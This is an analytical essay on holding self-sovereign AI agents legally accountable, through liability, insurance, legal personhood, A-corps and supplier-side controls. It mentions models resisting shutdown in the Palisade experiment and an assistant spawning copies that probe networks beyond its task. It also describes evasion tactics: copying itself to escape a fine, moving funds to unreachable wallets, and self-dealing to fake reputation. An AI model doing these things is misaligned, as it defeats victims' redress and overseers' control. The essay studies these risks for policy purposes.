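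Limited wealth also distorts the decision to launch. If the agent brings in $30,000 a year, a programmer with $200,000 gains an average of $26,000 a year after her expected liability of $4,000, while everyone else faces an expected loss of $1 million a year. Raising the damages would not change her calculation, since she already could not pay them in full. She could reduce her liability further by launching the agent through a company with almost no assets, although courts sometimes make owners pay when they have deliberately underfunded a company. The threat of prison does not depend on wealth, which is one reason some people would make releasing such an agent a crime.

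### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for defendants who cannot pay. Most countries already require it of drivers, many of whom could not pay for a serious crash. If the programmer had to carry $50 million of cover, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $1 million a year without the safeguard and $250,000 with it. She would therefore spend $100,000 on the safeguard to save $750,000 in premiums. Her costs would then be $350,000 a year against earnings of $30,000, so she would not launch the agent, which is the right outcome given the risk.

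The result depends on whether the insurer can check that the safeguard exists. An insurer that cannot check will charge everyone the same, so the programmer will save nothing by adding the safeguard. The proofs that sealed hardware produces might help insurers check. But an insurer also needs a record of past losses to estimate the 2 percent, and self-sovereign agents barely have one. Many agents may also run on the same model and fail in the same week, and insurers most dislike losses that occur together. Some insurers already want to avoid covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

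Deliberate release also creates an insurance problem, because California's Insurance Code bars insurers from covering a loss that the insured caused by a willful act. The programmer did not will the theft, so her policy might pay. An insurer would at least dispute coverage for someone who released an agent to prove that nobody could stop it.

An unstoppable agent may also outlast its insurance policy. If the programmer stops paying after a year, the agent keeps running without cover, whereas the state can take an uninsured driver's car off the road. The premium paid at launch would therefore have to cover the agent's whole future. At 5 percent interest, covering a risk that costs $1 million a year indefinitely would take $20 million upfront ($1 million ÷ 0.05). An agent that its deployer can switch off needs cover only while it is running. Premiums that reflected this difference would make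 unstoppable agents far more expensive to insure than others, and very few people could afford to launch one legally.

A bond avoids the problem of lapsed premiums because the deployer hands over the money before launch and loses it if the agent does harm. The bond can be smaller than the harm and still change her behavior. If she posts $7 million, the safeguard saves her an expected $105,000 a year, slightly more than it costs. But a bond that size, though enough to deter her, would repay victims of the theft only 14 percent of their loss. Somebody would also have to decide when to return the money. That is easy if someone can prove the agent has shut down, but one of the builders whom Hu and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone could.

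Spaceflight is an encouraging precedent for compulsory insurance. American law requires a company launching a rocket commercially to show that it can pay for the largest loss it will probably cause to others, up to $500 million, and companies usually do this by buying insurance. The requirement works because nobody may launch without a license and a rocket is hard to hide. Rockets also generally carry a system for destroying them if they veer off course, so regulators do not rely on insurance alone. Someone deploying an agent needs no comparable license and can rent computing power from a market where nobody approves customers. Compulsory insurance would therefore reach only careful deployers, unless suppliers of computing power refused to run uninsured agents.

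The European Parliament proposed a version for AI in October 2020. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable and required to carry insurance, and could not have excused themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The proposal capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses, a small fraction of the amount stolen in the example. It also defined an operator partly as someone who exercises a degree of control over the risk, so a deployer who had surrendered all control might have argued that she was not an operator. The Commission never adopted the scheme.

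Motor insurance works even though some drivers have none, because other drivers cover the cost. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A levy on AI developers or computing companies could support a similar fund for victims of agents, and it would pay even when nobody knew who the deployer was. Companies whose own agents can be switched off would bear most of the cost. The fund would repay the lending service's customers their $50 million, but the stolen money would stay in a wallet that only the agent could open.

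## The view that the agent itself should be answerable

Supporters of this view see the agent as the obvious defendant because the stolen $50 million is in its own wallet. They would give it legal personality so that victims could sue it and a judge could order it to pay from its own funds, even if nobody ever found the person who launched it.

Someone who thinks an AI agent has no inner life can still want to be able to sue it, because "person" means different things in ethics and in law. Philosophers usually mean a being whose interests matter for their own sake, while lawyers mean anything that can own property, owe money or appear in court in its own name. A supermarket chain is a legal person even though it feels nothing, and slave-owning societies withheld legal personality from millions of human beings.

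The main proposals all rely on this separation. They differ on whether an agent needs rights as well as duties, and on what counts as one agent.

### A defendant with its own wallet

Qu and colleagues suggest a limited legal personality that works like a company's. Victims and regulators could sue a self-sovereign agent, obtain an order against it, fine it, and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. The agent would not gain human-like rights. The practical reason for the proposal is that a court needs a stable target that holds assets if it wants to order an audit or compensation.

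They attach two conditions. Courts should be able to freeze or seize the agent's funds, and people who materially helped to deploy the agent or who benefit from it should remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. The victims of the $50 million theft could then sue both a programmer with perhaps $200,000 and an agent with more than enough to repay them. But they can collect from the agent only if somebody can move its money. An exchange that holds coins for the agent can obey a court order, but if the only key is inside sealed hardware, the victims can't collect from the agent even if they win their case.

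*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar proposal based on a more general theory. It treats personhood as a bundle of duties and rights that a community assigns for its own purposes, and argues that lawmakers can assign some of them without the others. An agent could make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote or any claim to be conscious. The agent would need what the paper calls addressability, a stable name or registration that lets others find it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations.

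Their main example is the arrested ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the vessel itself. Officers detain it in port, and if nobody pays, the court sells it. Leibo and colleagues would treat an AI system the same way if it paid its own server costs and caused harm years after its owner had died. A court could seize its operating money or "arrest" its software. They contrast the ship, which mostly owes duties to others, with New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 and is mostly owed duties by others.

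The comparison with ships is weaker than it looks. Port officers can detain a ship because it is a large object that has to dock somewhere, and a buyer will pay for it because a new crew can steer it. An agent that runs in sealed hardware and takes orders from nobody doesn't have to dock anywhere, and a new owner couldn't steer it. Arrest also works largely by putting pressure on the owner, who usually comes forward with money to get the ship back. It should therefore work best against an agent whose owner is hiding but still wants it, and worst against the ownerless agent that Leibo and colleagues had in mind.

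### Duties without personhood

Others would give agents duties without settling whether they should also have rights. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, particularly in high-stakes work such as government. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman" because it would carry out unlawful orders that many human officials would refuse.

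*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) identifies a gap in the proposal. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not legal persons, so they have no legal duties to follow. O'Keefe suggests making them "legal actors", which would have real legal duties but need not have any rights. The article takes no position on whether they should later become full legal persons.

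A simpler alternative is for a court to say that an agent broke the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) comes close to this when it observes that agents will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, however the law classifies them. O'Keefe thinks the comparison with humans will fail because an agent may delegate work to copies of itself, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase its own memory, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. A legislature also could not use this method to write a rule that applies only to AI, because no human could break it.

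Giving an agent real legal duties would also affect the liability of the people behind it. In the theft example, the programmer escaped vicarious liability partly because software cannot commit a legal wrong. If the agent had a duty not to steal, that obstacle would disappear, although the victims would still have to show a relationship like employment between the programmer and the agent. Imposing duties on an agent can therefore make its deployer easier to sue, contrary to the common fear that it must make suing harder.

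But an agent with duties and no property cannot pay a fine. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a possible answer in existing law. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts, a type of pooled investment, are not legal persons, yet each has its own tax identity and a separate pool of assets. A claimant can reach those assets without making the investors personally liable. A regulator must approve such a fund before it operates and can later suspend or close it. An AI agent could pay fines from a similar pool, such as computing credit held in escrow.

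These funds show that a legislature need not invent much. They are less helpful with an agent that nobody controls, because each fund has a manager, trustee or administrator who carries out the regulator's orders. Hernandez Delgado also doubts that training can make agents obey the law reliably, since an agent may learn to behave well only while somebody is testing it.

### Thick identification

Before a court can punish an agent, it has to know which agent acted and be able to recognize that agent later. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this *thick identification*, as opposed to *thin identification*, which ties an act to a human or company. They want to divide running AI systems into lasting units, each with coherent goals.

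A penalty deters only if it frustrates the goals of whoever did the harm. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, the authorities punish Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins care only that at least one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give her all their money before the authorities collect the fine. A sensible court would treat the twins as two people in the first case and as one in the second.

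With AI agents, a court would face this choice constantly. In another example from Arbel and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, federal investigators arrive because something in the group has been using a defense contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, nobody recognizes the one that approved the connection, and there could be one culprit or dozens.

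Copying is a problem because a copy may include only the model's weights, or also its instructions, or also its memory of everything it has done. If two programs both remember planning a fraud, there is equal reason to treat each as the one that planned it. If agents merge, pooling their memories and funds, an innocent one may take on a guilty one's past. When an agent splits, each part may keep only some of the instructions that led to the crime. An agent can also change gradually, as new weights, prompts and memories replace the old ones, until nothing remains of the program that caused the harm.

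Researchers cannot yet read an agent's goals reliably from its weights, and behavior is an uncertain guide because two agents may act alike for different reasons. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. They infer that at least some models care about what happens to their copies. The result fits that inference, but the more dramatic prompt might have changed the models' behavior for other reasons.

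### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid these questions with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to put their names on record, which many American states do not require of an ordinary limited liability company.

The owner gives an AI manager a cryptographic master key, which the manager can use to issue limited permissions to other AIs. For example, one AI may be allowed to view the network settings and another to spend up to $100. A bank or shop can use a public registry to check in a fraction of a second that a permission is genuine and covers the transaction.

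Anything done with a valid key counts as the company's act. The company cannot argue that a rogue assistant exceeded its authority, because the company is the smallest AI unit the law recognizes. The court therefore checks whose key signed for a purchase and no longer has to work out which of seventeen copies approved it.

That gives the court a name, but it does not make the AIs behind it act as one agent. Arbel and colleagues expect two pressures to do that. First, AIs need computing power and money whatever their goals are, so a manager that shares its key with an AI with different goals risks losing everything. It will therefore give broad powers only to AIs that it expects to share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest. Second, managers that judge badly will bankrupt their companies, so over time the surviving companies should be those that act consistently. A fine on one of these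 companies should then deter every AI with real power inside it.

The first pressure is plausible, at least for agents that can judge each other's goals. The second is less comforting, because each failed company may have harmed people before it went bankrupt. Competition also rewards companies that stay solvent, including those that do so by stealing without getting caught. The theory works only if enforcement is good enough to make crime unprofitable.

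An A-corp's profits belong to its human owner, who could take them all as dividends and close the company. An AI manager that expects this has less reason to protect the company's funds. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that sensible owners would let their AIs spend some of the money on the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary. The scheme also assumes that AI agents respond to penalties, which is a separate empirical question.

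They do not expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They would therefore eventually require any AI that takes significant public actions to act through a registered company. Businesses would have to check its credentials, and those that failed to might share liability for any harm. An unregistered agent would struggle to buy computing power. If an agent is built to resist being stopped, businesses' refusal to deal with it may matter more than a lawsuit.

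### A fined agent that copies itself

Suppose an agent holds $2 million, half of it from fraud, and a regulator fines it $1.5 million. Before the fine is due, the agent starts an exact copy of itself on another machine and sends $1.9 million to the copy's new wallet, leaving the original with $100,000.

What the regulator can collect depends on how the law counts agents and where the money went. The figures ignore running costs.

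| Legal treatment | Amount collected | Result of the fraud for the two copies together |
|---|---|---|
| Each running copy is a separate agent | $100,000 | $900,000 gain |
| All copies of the model are one agent | $1.5 million | $500,000 loss |
| A-corp, with the money moved to another A-corp | $1.5 million | $500,000 loss |
| A-corp, with the money moved to an unregistered wallet that nobody else can open | $100,000 | $900,000 gain |

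If each copy is a separate agent, the fine fails because the copies share a goal and lose little when one of them goes broke. Treating all copies of the model as one agent fixes this but creates a worse problem for open-weight models, since thousands of strangers may run the same weights for unrelated purposes and would all become liable for the fraud. A court could instead look for evidence that the copies share goals. The transfer is good evidence, because an agent that cared only about its own success would be unlikely to give its fortune to a rival, even an identical one.

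Under the A-corp system, the regulator could seek to undo the transfer without deciding whether the copy is the same agent. American law already lets creditors undo a transfer that a debtor made to keep money from them. Courts infer that intention from signs such as the debtor transferring nearly everything it owned, the recipient being a close associate, and the transfer happening after a claim arose. All three are present here, and the receiving company has no good defense because it gave nothing in return. Today the regulator would have trouble even starting such a case, because the law requires a debtor, and an agent can't be one if it cannot legally own or owe anything.

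The A-corp scheme is more convincing as a way to identify agents than as a way to seize their money, because it does not help once the money leaves the system. If the agent sends the $1.9 million to a private wallet whose key only it holds, a court can declare the transfer void, but nobody else can return the money. The agent can still spend it with any supplier that doesn't check credentials.

An agent might also plan ahead by putting each risky project into a separate A-corp with very little money. Arbel and colleagues reply that the cost of registering and funding companies would discourage this. Whether it would depends on how much money the law requires each company to hold, since forming an ordinary limited liability company in the United States costs a few hundred dollars at most.

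Company law handles mergers better than splits, because the surviving company in a merger normally takes on the debts of both. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson used a Texas procedure to divide a subsidiary and place its liability for talc products in a new company, which promptly filed for bankruptcy. Courts rejected that bankruptcy and two later attempts, but only after years of litigation, even though the company was easy to locate. An agent could divide itself much faster than a company can.

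### Software that already runs a company

Some legal scholars think agents can obtain much of this without any new statute. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that a limited liability company (LLC) could serve as a legal shell for software that earns and spends its own money. An LLC is a legal person whose owners, called members, do not normally have to pay its debts. They set most of its rules themselves in a private contract, the operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, describes a method with four steps:

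1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement.
3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
4. The person leaves, and the company continues without members.

A program's output can have legal effect without any court or legislature recognizing the program as a person. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, explains that a contract can attach legal consequences to any state of a program that people can observe. If the agreement commits the company to buy whenever the program outputs "buy", that output binds the company. Decisions that no human has considered can already be legally binding. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern gives the example of a colleague whose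 pay rise went through in a computerized batch. Perhaps nobody knew about that particular raise, but it was still binding.

The fourth step is the doubtful one, because many state statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, and critics doubt that a private agreement can override this. Bayern (2019) replies that this matters little in practice, because a company could keep thousands of members who may act only unanimously, and so never act, or one member who has promised by contract never to change the agreement. Either arrangement would satisfy the statute and leave the software in charge. Bayern adds that states generally respect the internal rules of companies formed elsewhere, so one permissive jurisdiction may be enough.

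That reply is persuasive about control, but it does not show that a court would tolerate the arrangement once it had caused serious harm, since judges can look past formalities that people use to commit fraud. The method also lets victims sue the company and take whatever it owns, although the agent decides how much to keep in the company's name.

LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepts Bayern's demonstration in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and finds it alarming. In a newspaper article also titled *Algorithmic entities* (2018), LoPucki goes further and describes a consensus among legal scholars that anyone may lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. "Consensus" seems too strong, since critics dispute at least one version of the method.

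LoPucki argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that companies controlled by programs would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that humans control. A program doesn't risk prison as a human crime boss does. The company would also give the program a respectable identity, letting it trade and build wealth without anyone realizing that no human was in charge.

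Company law makes this hard to prevent. Most countries offer a type of company that an algorithm could control, and companies can move between jurisdictions. Governments that compete for registration fees have little reason to turn away algorithm-controlled companies, and often do not know who controls the companies they register. In the United States, they are less likely to know now than when LoPucki wrote. Delaware asks a new LLC for little more than its name and a registered agent's details, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal government.

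Arbel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same risk. They see AI-run companies with publicly identified owners and verified keys as a way to prevent crime, and they expect access to American markets and computing power to give companies a reason to register. LoPucki fears hidden control, which Arbel and colleagues would ban, so the two positions are closer than they appear. They disagree about whether a government could enforce disclosure while other jurisdictions still sell anonymity.

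Wyoming and Tennessee have already taken a partial step toward making agents themselves answerable. Both let decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members govern them partly through blockchain software, register as legal entities. Wyoming's original 2021 statute admitted only organizations that could update their smart contracts, which excluded the immutable programs that pose the most difficulty for accountability.

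### Liability shields, empty accounts and owners in name only

The best-known objection is that people would use an AI's legal personality to protect themselves. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made it in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make an AI a legal person, since lawmakers can give legal personality to almost anything. But they worry that people would assign their risky activities to an artificial person, keep the profits, and leave victims with a defendant that has no money and cannot suffer punishment.

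English courts dealt with a human version of this after the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilize tin prices, ran out of money in 1985 and left debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled that the member states did not have to pay, because the council was a separate legal person. The states later settled for part of the debt, but the creditors could not have forced them to.

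Qu and colleagues share the concern, so they would keep enablers and beneficiaries liable. Arbel and colleagues would let an A-corp's owners risk only what they have invested, partly to encourage people to register. They reply that owners would still be liable for harm they ordered and for negligence in creating the system, and that courts could "pierce the veil", making owners pay personally if they had committed fraud or put too little money into the company.

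The last of these protections is less reliable than it sounds. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a businessman had allegedly divided a taxi fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court ruled that this was not enough to make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Someone who divided a swarm of agents among ten A-corps would cite the same case. Legislatures could set a stricter rule for AI-run companies, and Arbel and colleagues say that courts should develop owners' liability aggressively. Until legislatures or courts do so, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant are right about limited liability.

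Giving an AI agent legal duties without personhood is less open to this abuse, because an entity with no right to own property cannot shelter anyone else's. Diamantis, Arbel and Salib all co-wrote O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), a paper with 32 authors in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

Even when nobody intends any abuse, an agent that pays for its own computing power may keep only a few weeks' expenses in reserve, which would leave it as unable to pay damages as the programmer. Compulsory insurance or a minimum reserve would help, but an agent with no human sponsor might be unable to afford either. The law would then have to deny it registration, which is close to banning it.

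Supporters can fairly reply that some agents are rich, like the one in the theft example. Being able to sue an agent only when it has money is still better for victims than never being able to sue it, provided the deployer stays liable too.

Another worry about the A-corp is its human owners. They must be identifiable people, but an owner who has given the master key to an AI may understand little of what it does. If the agent runs in sealed hardware, it will keep running even after the owner closes the company. People might even sell their names, as nominee directors already do for shell companies. The public record would then list an owner to blame who never had any control over the agent.

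Limited liability is a partial answer, since it keeps an owner from losing everything over something they could not have avoided. But if the owner has little at stake and no control, registration achieves almost nothing. A better answer is to register a company only if its owner keeps a working power to stop the AI, and to treat giving up that power as a wrong in itself. Under that condition, an A-corp could not be used to run a self-sovereign agent.

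*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the registry without giving the agent legal personality. An AI agent would be a registered legal object, more like a car than a company, and would always belong to at least one identified legal person. Software would check each action against legal instructions attached to the agent, and revoking the registration would end its authority to act. This avoids the liability shield because the person remains the only defendant. Like the A-corp, the design is weak against anyone who never registers, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits.

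### The European Parliament, the Law Commission and American states

Official bodies have mostly moved away from legal personality for AI. In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to consider several solutions to liability. One was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. This was a long-term option, and the resolution did not create the status.

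In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 specialists in AI, law and other fields called the idea inappropriate on ethical and legal grounds. They argued that a company is a poor model for a robot because human beings always represent and direct a company. Bayern denies that a company always has human beings behind it. An expert group that advised the Commission concluded in 2019 that giving autonomous systems legal personality was unnecessary, because existing persons could bear responsibility for the harm such systems cause.

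Parliament reversed itself in October 2020. The resolution that proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI also stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. A separate resolution on intellectual property, adopted the same day, also rejected legal personality for AI. The word "nearly" allows for unusual cases in which an agent has changed or reproduced far beyond any human decision.

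The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reopened the question in a July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law. It was concerned that an autonomous system could cause harm for which no person is liable. It raised legal personality for AI systems as a potentially radical way to fill such gaps, but noted the danger that developers would use it to shield themselves from liability. The Commission made no recommendation, though it treated legal personality as a question lawmakers may have to decide.

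Several American states have already decided against legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, along with personhood for animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah forbade government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognizing AI personhood in 2024. The lists of excluded entities suggest that legislators were at least as concerned with rights for rivers and animals as with suing software. California's AB 316 does not mention personhood, but it bars the defense a careless deployer would most want from an AI's separate legal status.

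The bans on personhood would stop a state from adopting Qu and colleagues' proposal in its simple form. It is less clear that they would block O'Keefe's, since an entity with duties and no rights may not count as a person. They probably would not affect Bayern's method, because the legal person there is an ordinary LLC and the software only makes its decisions. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would address that method by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It would also deny them legal personhood.

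## The view that control should rest with the services an agent depends on

A judgment against the agent that stole $50 million would be hard to collect if only the agent can open its wallet. But the agent still needs a machine to run on, a model, money that suppliers will accept, and accounts on the services where it trades or finds customers. On this view, the law should govern the agent through its suppliers, by setting rules on whom they may serve and what their systems must check. The law could do this even when nobody is accountable for the agent itself.

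The view relies on the fact that a large language model needs heavy computation, which somebody has to pay for, whereas most software costs almost nothing to copy and run. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, considers this cost the only limit that the technology itself places on how far agents can multiply. People would have to create most other limits.

### Rules addressed to an actor and rules built into the system

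Most laws on AI tell somebody what to do and penalize disobedience. Hu and Rong call these regulative rules. They contrast them with constitutive rules, a term from the philosopher John Searle, which define what counts as an action. A chess player who slides a bishop along a row has failed to make a move rather than committed an offense. Similarly, a payment system can reject any transfer that lacks a valid identifier, and it doesn't need to punish the sender because the transfer never happens.

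A regulative rule works only if the authorities can identify a person, see whether that person complies, and exercise jurisdiction over them, and if the person's compliance changes what the agent does. All four conditions can fail if the agent's deployer uses a pseudonym, the agent runs in sealed hardware in several countries, and nobody else holds its keys. A rule built into the payment system needs none of these conditions, because the system rejects the transfer whoever sent it. Hu and Rong compare such rules to the barrier down the middle of a highway, which works whatever the driver intends or knows about traffic law.

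Someone still has to build the barrier, and Hu and Rong accept that a government wanting such rules must address the people who can write them, such as chip makers, the developers who maintain a blockchain's software, and the bodies that certify hardware. A law ordering a chip maker to build in a check is itself a regulative rule, so the distinction is less fundamental than it first appears. It is still useful in practice because the government can look for a few established organizations instead of one anonymous deployer. The drawback is that designers must write a constitutive rule before anyone knows how the agents will behave, whereas a court can decide on a penalty after an accident.

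### ERC-8004: a register of agents

Hu and Rong's two examples are draft standards for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs many smart contracts. Such standards are shared specifications that let different developers' programs work together, and nobody has to adopt them.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a blockchain address and a web domain, where the agent publishes a description of its services. The reputation registry records which clients may leave feedback on which agents, but the ratings are stored elsewhere. The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work, scored from 0 to 100. A validator might run the job again, or a program might check a proof from sealed hardware. The proof lets outsiders verify some of what a sealed agent produces without seeing inside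 it.

Hu and Rong present ERC-8004 as a response to the accountability gap. They conclude that it makes unidentified action impossible, because an unregistered agent cannot build up a reputation, obtain validation or appear in the directory. This is true only inside the registry. De Rossi and colleagues leave payments out of the standard, so an unregistered agent can still trade with anybody who does not consult the registry. Hu and Rong acknowledge that such standards govern only the agents that enter them.

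A bigger weakness is that almost any agent can register. The original draft requires a blockchain address and a domain but not a human name, and it leaves users to check whether the domain belongs to the agent. Only the agent's own address can change its entry. The draft describes the identifier as "censorship-resistant", which also means that no court or regulator can remove a thief's entry. In a later version on the Ethereum standards site, identities are transferable tokens, so the holder of a well-regarded identity could sell it to an agent with a bad record.

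This is fine if the aim is to help strangers do business. But a victim who looks up the agent that robbed them will find a number, a wallet and a web address, which closes much less of the accountability gap than Hu and Rong suggest. The registry has been running on Ethereum's main network since January 29, 2026, according to RNWY, a site that publishes trust scores for agents. RNWY counts more than 150,000 registered agents, but registration requires so little that this figure doesn't show how many of them do any work.

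### ERC-8183: payment after approval

The second standard deals with money. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out how a smart contract can hold a payment until somebody approves the work:

1. A client creates a job with a deadline and names a provider to do it and an evaluator to judge it.
2. The client locks the payment in the contract.
3. The provider submits the work.
4. The evaluator approves it, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
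5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger the refund.

Hu and Rong offer this as a response to the incapacitation gap. Nobody needs to be able to stop the agent, because an agent that fails the evaluation does not get paid. They contrast this arrangement with Tornado Cash, which transferred money without any such check.

The evaluator, however, judges whether the provider did the job, not whether the job was legal. The client can also serve as the evaluator, so a client who hires an agent to break into a company can truthfully attest that the agent did the job. Identity and reputation checks are optional. The client chooses them when creating the job, and a client who wants a crime committed will not choose them. Ethernal, a blockchain software company, notes that the standard also has no arbitration or dispute procedure. An agent can also avoid the arrangement by accepting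 an ordinary transfer.

An agent could also use the standard to fake a good reputation. With three wallets, it can act as client, provider and evaluator. If the platform takes a 1 percent fee on completed jobs, the agent can pay itself $100 for an imaginary job, send the money back to the first wallet, replace the $1 lost to the fee, and repeat this until it has fifty approved jobs on its record. This would cost about $50 plus transaction costs. In the public *ERC-8183* discussion thread, one contributor described a remedy in which evaluators put down a deposit that they lose for bad judgments, and a partly random draw assigns them to jobs so that clients cannot pick their own. This would make cheating expensive, provided that people reading the reputation ignore jobs approved in any other way.

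Both standards are more useful as tools for honest parties than as controls on dishonest ones. They could help control dishonest parties if an important supplier refused to deal with agents that did not follow them, but most of the control would then come from the supplier's refusal.

### Identity checks on buyers of computing power

Computing power is the most promising place for such a refusal, because every agent has to run somewhere. The seller verifies the customer's identity and keeps a record, much as a bank does before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies do this for foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

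The method suits sealed hardware unusually well because a host can know who is paying for the machine even though it cannot see what the sealed program is doing. The record also gives a court a name to start from, which is the thin identification that Arbel and colleagues describe.

Deciding which customers to check is harder. Ball thinks that nobody should be able to hold an anonymous Amazon Web Services account "with access to large-scale computing resources", but many self-sovereign agents would not need such an account. A cheap model costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, according to figures from Qu and colleagues, so an agent using one would be a very small customer. Rules aimed at the training of large models miss such agents entirely. The Commerce Department's proposal would also have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models, and a 2023 executive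 order, since revoked, had provisionally set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach that total. To catch one running agent, a seller would have to check everyone who rents a single machine, including students and hobbyists.

The name on the account may also be misleading. It could belong to a reseller, someone paid to lend their identity, or a victim of identity theft. An orphaned agent's account may carry the real name of someone who has died. Asking customers to confirm their identity every year would deal with this last case, because the named customer could not respond.

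Some agents would face no check. Hu and Rong name Akash and io.net as open computing markets where nobody approves customers. A government could try to put the duty on each hardware owner, or on whoever maintains the market's software, but neither has the staff or records of a cloud company. An agent might also run on a computer that somebody already owns, and Hu and Rong give the example of a Mac Mini, a small desktop machine, running a model with 27 billion parameters. No seller of computing power would be involved to ask for identification.

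### Ball's identification plan

Ball would apply the check to the agent as well as the account. Each agent would have a unique, permanent identifier, much as an American has a Social Security number. An agent working for somebody would show that it belongs to that person whenever it ordered a product or contacted a business, and in many cases the law would require this. An agent with no human behind it would have its own identifier.

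Self-sovereign agents could then trade lawfully. If one committed a crime, the system would flag it, blacklist it from the legitimate economy, and freeze its assets, while the others could keep selling their services. Ball opposes a complete ban, which he compares to the war on drugs, because he thinks it would leave every such agent with crime as its only way to pay for computing. He would still restrict what ownerless agents can do in the physical world. By default they could not buy up houses, for example, and only an agent connected to a responsible human could operate a bulldozer.

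This gives an agent that responds to incentives a reason to behave well, which outright refusal does not. The plan's weak point is the identifier, because a blacklist is useful only if the agent cannot get a new one. Ball considers two designs. If each running agent has its own identifier, a blacklisted agent can start a copy with a clean record. If the identifier belongs to the model or model family, the copy is blacklisted too, but so is every other self-sovereign agent that uses the same model, including honest ones. Ball sees a benefit in this collective punishment, because he expects AI agents to do most of the research at AI companies within a few years and thinks it would give them a reason to make their successors trustworthy. He concedes that the threshold for blacklisting a model would need to be much higher than one criminal agent.

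Neither design works well for open-weight models. Punishing the whole family has the same drawback as fining every copy of a model, and someone who alters a model enough can dispute that it is still the same one. A third option, which Ball does not discuss, is to require a new ownerless agent to post a deposit before it receives an identifier. Copies would then cost money, and an agent with a long clean record would have something to lose.

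### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system that Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, excludes ownerless agents. Its registry does not accept ambiguous ownership, so an agent set up to act on its own behalf cannot register.

An agent's owner sets its limits in advance, in a legal document that software can also read. The limits might include a maximum payment, a list of approved trading partners and an expiry date. Software checks each action against this document and can allow it, deny it or send it to a human. When the agent deals with another organization, it presents a digital credential, which that organization's software checks against signed records from the registry. This check does not require a live connection, so it can be quick.

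The most distinctive feature is that an agent's authority lapses without anyone having to notice that its owner has died or find the machine. The agent's credential is valid only within set limits, and its authority ends when the credential expires. The agent may also have to contact its home system at intervals, and it loses its authority if it fails to do so for too long. If somebody does notice, revoking the credential ends the agent's authority sooner and also cancels the credentials of every sub-agent whose authority came from it. An organization that has not yet heard about the revocation can keep accepting a credential only until it expires, which takes at most a day if credentials last a day.

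Blycha and colleagues call revocation a "legal kill switch". The term could mislead, because revocation ends the agent's permission to act but leaves the program running, except on devices with special chips that turn a revocation into a hardware stop. A program that is still running can act wherever nobody checks its permission.

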